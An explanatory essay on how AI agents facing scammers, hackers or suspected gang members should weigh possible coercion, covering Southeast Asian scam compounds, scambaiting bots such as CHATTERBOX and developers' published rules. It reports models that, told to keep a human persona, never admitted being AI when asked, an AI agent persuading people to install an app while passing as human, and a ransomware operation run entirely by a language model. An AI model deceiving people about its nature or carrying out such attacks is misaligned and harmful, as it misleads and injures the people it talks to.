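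It is unclear how many of the workers are captives. UNOG Newsroom's *Hundreds of thousands trafficked into online criminality in southeast Asia* gives earlier UN estimates of at least 120,000 people held in Myanmar and around 100,000 in Cambodia. UN Human Rights Office's *UN report details grave abuses against those trafficked into scam centres* (2026) also refers to hundreds of thousands of trafficked people. But the UN migration agency counts up to 300,000 workers and only tens of thousands of trafficking victims, according to The Straits Times' *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centres is surging* (2026). On those figures, at most about a third of the workers are victims, whereas the UN Human Rights Office thinks recruiters deceived most of the workers about the work or the conditions. Software that tried to detect coercion would therefore have a very uncertain base rate.

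Governments have done more about the compounds since early 2025. That February, about 7,000 people left centres on the Thailand-Myanmar border in just over two weeks. In October the United States and Britain imposed sanctions on 146 people linked to the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, and American authorities seized bitcoin worth $14 billion. But centres often reopen or move after a raid. AsiaOne's *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centres still operating despite crackdowns* (2026) reported in June that Amnesty International had found that Cambodia had intervened at only 24 of 86 sites. The same month, NPR's *Freed from Cambodia's scam compounds, trafficking victims face a new crisis* (2026) described thousands of freed workers stranded in Phnom Penh.

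### Victims who have committed crimes

Under the non-punishment principle, states should not punish trafficking victims for crimes they committed as a direct result of being trafficked. The binding rule in Southeast Asia is weaker, because ASEAN's convention against trafficking requires states only to "consider" not holding victims liable, "in appropriate cases" and subject to their own laws.

ASEAN's non-binding guideline (2025) is more generous. It applies the principle regardless of how serious the crime is, and gives cyber-scamming and terrorism as examples. It does not grant immunity, so a court could still punish a scam worker for a crime unconnected with the trafficking.

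The principle covers more people than the defence of duress. A defendant pleading duress normally has to point to a serious threat, but a trafficker may have used only deception or abused the victim's vulnerability. In either case, the victim's agreement to the exploitation makes no legal difference.

One of ASEAN's arguments is that trafficked people lack criminal intent. This seems wrong about the scam worker, who has an excuse but writes each message on purpose. ASEAN's practical argument is stronger. Traffickers tell their victims that the police will arrest them if they escape. When police do arrest escaped victims, they make that threat credible and lose potential witnesses.

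Governments often fail to apply the principle. Between September 2022 and December 2024, 6,364 people were removed from a special economic zone in Laos, and only 25, or 0.4 per cent, were formally recognised as trafficking victims. Thai organisations told OHCHR they had helped 34 victims whom the authorities had arrested, some of whom spent years in detention. A Thai court cleared eight of them in July 2025.

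One obstacle is that current approaches often require proof of a definite link between the crime and the trafficking, according to the law professor Rachel Wechsler, cited in the law journal article *Pig‑Butchering Scams and the Non‑Punishment Principle*. The article adds that Indonesia has charged some returning workers with fraud. A worker whose managers kept her phone and contract may have little evidence to show a court. ASEAN accepts that criminals may pretend to be victims, but sees a greater risk that states will fail to protect real victims. The Laotian figures support ASEAN's view, since it is hard to believe that only 25 of those people were victims.

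### The person sending the messages

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, most of them low-level workers who had survived trafficking. Their paper, *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, describes a scam in three stages. First, a worker contacts strangers and picks out promising ones. The worker then spends weeks winning their trust. Finally, senior staff take over to extract the money. In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87 per cent worked only on the first two stages. An AI agent that answers a friendly message from a scam operation will therefore mostly be talking to people at the bottom of the organisation.

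A bank can stop a payment to a fake investment site without deciding whether the person who sent the link is guilty, because it only needs evidence about where the money is going. Judging the messages is harder because the early ones are just friendly. Gressel and colleagues tested three commercial filters on 250 artificial conversations from the first two stages, and the filters raised only a few flags, all for harmless remarks. Blocking a payment may hurt the worker by making her miss her target, but even the harm-reducing rule requires the bank to block it.

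Some people go further and practise scambaiting, posing as victims to waste a scammer's time or collect evidence. *Beyond the Prank* (Alsyefi, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 volunteers who do this to fraudsters posing as technical support staff. Most considered it a public service, and many concentrated on gathering evidence to report. One said, "I'm just having fun wasting their time." Which?, the British consumer organisation, objects to cruelty towards scam callers because poverty or coercion may have driven some of them into scamming. It cites a survey in which 64 per cent of scambaiters had wasted a scammer's time, 29 per cent had mocked or deceived one and 10 per cent had hacked one.

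Machines can do this on a much larger scale. *Send to which account?* (2025) describes early examples such as Lenny, which played recorded phrases to phone scammers, and Re:Scam, which answered scam emails from templates. Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025), in *Victim as a Service*, built a more capable system called CHATTERBOX, which uses language models to play 37 invented people with artificial selfies. In seven weeks it talked to 568 scammer accounts. Not counting the shortest exchanges, its conversations lasted 7.8 days on average, and the longest lasted 46.

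The purpose of CHATTERBOX was to study scammers' methods and find out where they wanted money sent. Spokoyny and colleagues acknowledge that many of the people sending the messages are victims of trafficking, but expect no "tangible injury" to these workers because the system doesn't try to identify anyone. This overlooks the workers' quotas. A worker who spends a week messaging a fictitious person has less time to find somebody who will pay, which makes the quota harder to meet.

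The experiment probably did little harm of this kind. The scammers sent about 21,000 messages. If each took a minute, they spent about 350 hours, or 22 sixteen-hour shifts, divided among hundreds of accounts. A phone company that ran a million such conversations could do much more harm. None of these studies reports a case in which managers punished a worker because of a scambaiter, though such a case would be hard to trace.

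The risk also depends on how managers set targets. If they punish whichever team does worst, bots that waste every team's time equally will not change how many people are punished. If they set a fixed target, the bots will make more workers miss it. OHCHR describes both public torture of low-performing teams and punishment for missing a monthly figure.

On the other hand, a worker who is talking to a bot has less time for real victims. If he has forty conversations going and two are with bots, he may groom about 5 per cent fewer people. Wasting his time can therefore protect people, and this reason for doing it doesn't depend on his being guilty. But the protection is harder to demonstrate than that of blocking a payment, because workers drop unpromising targets early and look for others. Without evidence that it works, the main remaining reason to waste his time is that scammers deserve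 it, which may not be true of a captive.

A better reason to keep a scammer talking is to learn which accounts receive the money so that banks can block them. This takes time. In Spokoyny and colleagues' experiment, cryptocurrency addresses came up in only 2.9 per cent of conversations, typically after more than 70 messages. An account may also belong to a captive, since some compounds force workers to open accounts or hand over existing ones. One Thai woman faced criminal charges over her account even after she was rescued, and banks may bar such people permanently. A bank should freeze the account but treat the holder as a possible victim until someone has investigated.

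| What the agent does | What would justify it | Risk to a captive worker |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks a payment | Good evidence that the payment is part of a fraud | Punishment for a missed target |
| Keeps the worker talking | Evidence that this protects people or reveals accounts | The same, for longer |
| Mocks him or publishes his face | A judgment that he deserves it, at the least | Humiliation, reprisals, a lasting reputation as a criminal |
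| Names him to the police as a suspect | Evidence about his own part, and a check for trafficking | Arrest and prosecution |
| Refers him as a possible victim | Some sign of coercion, and a safe organisation to tell | Punishment if his captors find out |

An agent should not send names to the police automatically, because the risk also depends on which force receives them. Survivors told OHCHR that they had seen officers enter compounds to collect payments, and that managers knew about raids in advance. The Straits Times also ran a headline about Myanmar approving the death sentence for cyberscam offences. A trained person should decide whom to tell, and it may be better to start with an organisation that helps trafficking victims.

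The agent should wait for the worker to bring up whether he is a prisoner, because asking him could be dangerous. Supervisors watch what workers do and punish those who seek outside help. If he does raise the subject, the agent should pass the conversation to a specialist. Some scammers will fake a plea for help, but this gains them little if the payments stay blocked.

The tone of a scammer's messages is weak evidence of whether he is willing. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, often to polish or draft their replies. The scams may later become fully automated. In a week-long trial, 22 people chatted with a human and the researchers' AI agent, believing both were human. The agent persuaded 46 per cent of them to install a harmless app, while the human partners persuaded 18 per cent. Insiders said the main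 obstacle to full automation was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than the models. If that changes, scambaiting bots will increasingly waste the time of other bots, which harms nobody, but they may be unable to detect when a person is involved.

### What developers' rules say about the other side

AI developers' published rules for how their models should treat people mostly concern users. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models also covers people whose instructions Claude doesn't follow. Under it, Claude should still care about these people's wellbeing. In a negotiation, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. The constitution's standards for a good professional also include "not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf", where a principal is someone whose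 instructions Claude follows.

Read literally, this would stop Claude from posing as a lonely widow for six weeks, even to catch a fraudster. But the constitution leaves open whether Claude owes full honesty to someone who is trying to rob the user, and whether it matters that he is acting under threat.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including harm minimization, honesty and care, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. These values could protect a scam worker, but listing them does not settle how much his interests count against those of the user he is deceiving. Earlier versions were clearer that text from outsiders has no authority over the model by default. A scammer therefore can't give the model orders, but this doesn't determine how the model should treat him.

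Published rules do not guarantee how a model behaves either. Gressel and colleagues told GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to keep up a human persona, then asked them repeatedly whether they were AI, and none ever admitted it. Newer models may do better, but a scambaiter can also choose a model from another developer, as Spokoyny and colleagues did with DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2.

### Hackers

An agent defending a computer network knows even less about its adversary than one that chats with a scammer. It sees commands and network addresses, and there may be no person giving the commands. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) describe JadePuffer, which in July 2026 became the first documented ransomware operation carried out entirely by a language model. They argue that the people who launch the agent, build the tool and supply the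 model share responsibility for such attacks.

Some hackers may be coerced. North Korea, for example, sends computer specialists abroad to earn money for the state, which could punish their families at home. But a defender can close the connection and reset the stolen passwords without knowing whether the hacker is coerced. Hacking back is much harder to justify. The attack may come through a hijacked hospital computer, so the defender could harm people who had no part in it.

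### Scoring gang members

Some police and immigration officers have used points systems to decide whether somebody belongs to a gang. London's Metropolitan Police introduced its Gangs Matrix in 2012, after the 2011 riots. Officers listed people they believed to be gang members, and a formula gave each person a harm score based on police records and intelligence about violence and weapons. The score placed each person in a red, amber or green band.

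Amnesty International reported in 2018 that 78 per cent of the people on the Matrix were Black, compared with 13 per cent of London's population. About 40 per cent had a harm score of zero. Some of the evidence of gang membership was weak, such as sharing music videos that featured gang signs. Being on the list could still affect someone's housing or schooling, because the police shared it with other public bodies.

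The American points system was cruder. In 2025 the government invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law of 1798, to deport Venezuelans it considered members of the gang Tren de Aragua. Under its guide for officers, which became public through a court case, eight points were enough to classify someone as a member. Admitting membership was worth ten points. Tattoos thought to show loyalty to the gang were worth four, and clothes or insignia thought to show it were also worth four. If all of a person's points came from symbols and associations, officers were supposed to consult a supervisor and a lawyer.

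In March 2025 the United States flew 238 Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador, 137 of them under the Alien Enemies Act. CBS News found no criminal record for about three-quarters of the 238, though that does not prove that they weren't gang members. Officials said they had not relied on tattoos alone, but they had treated tattoos of crowns above the words "Mom" and "Dad" as evidence that one of the men, a make-up artist named Andry Hernández Romero, belonged to a gang.

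| | Gangs Matrix | Alien Enemies Act guide |
|---|---|---|
| Method | A formula applied to police records, not machine learning | A paper checklist |
| People affected | Mostly young Black men in London | Only Venezuelans, by design |
| Main weakness | Listed many people with no recent record of violence | Could count a tattoo and clothing as membership |
| Legal outcome | The police accepted in 2022 that they had operated it unlawfully, and scrapped it in 2024 | The Supreme Court required notice and a chance to object in April 2025; an appeals panel ruled the deportations unlawful that September, and the full court agreed to rehear the case |
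| Place to record coercion | No clear separation of victims from offenders | None |

Both systems did harm without AI. A language model could apply the same criteria to thousands of social media accounts in an afternoon, and would repeat the systems' mistakes faster. It might also make the results look more careful than they were, for instance by writing a fluent paragraph about each person's tattoos.

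Both systems were particularly bad for coerced people. British gangs recruit children to carry drugs, sometimes by inventing a debt and threatening their families. Britain's data protection regulator found in 2018 that the Matrix did not clearly distinguish victims of gang crime from perpetrators, which confused the people using it. The American guide gave points for appearing in group photographs with known members, and someone the gang was exploiting might well appear in them.

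Adding a field for coercion would help only if nobody could use it to raise a person's score. If a boy tells a social worker that a gang makes him carry drugs, his statement is evidence of coercion, but also of contact with the gang and of a crime. The social worker's note should go to the people who can protect him, and the scoring system should receive at most an instruction to lower his score or take him off the list.
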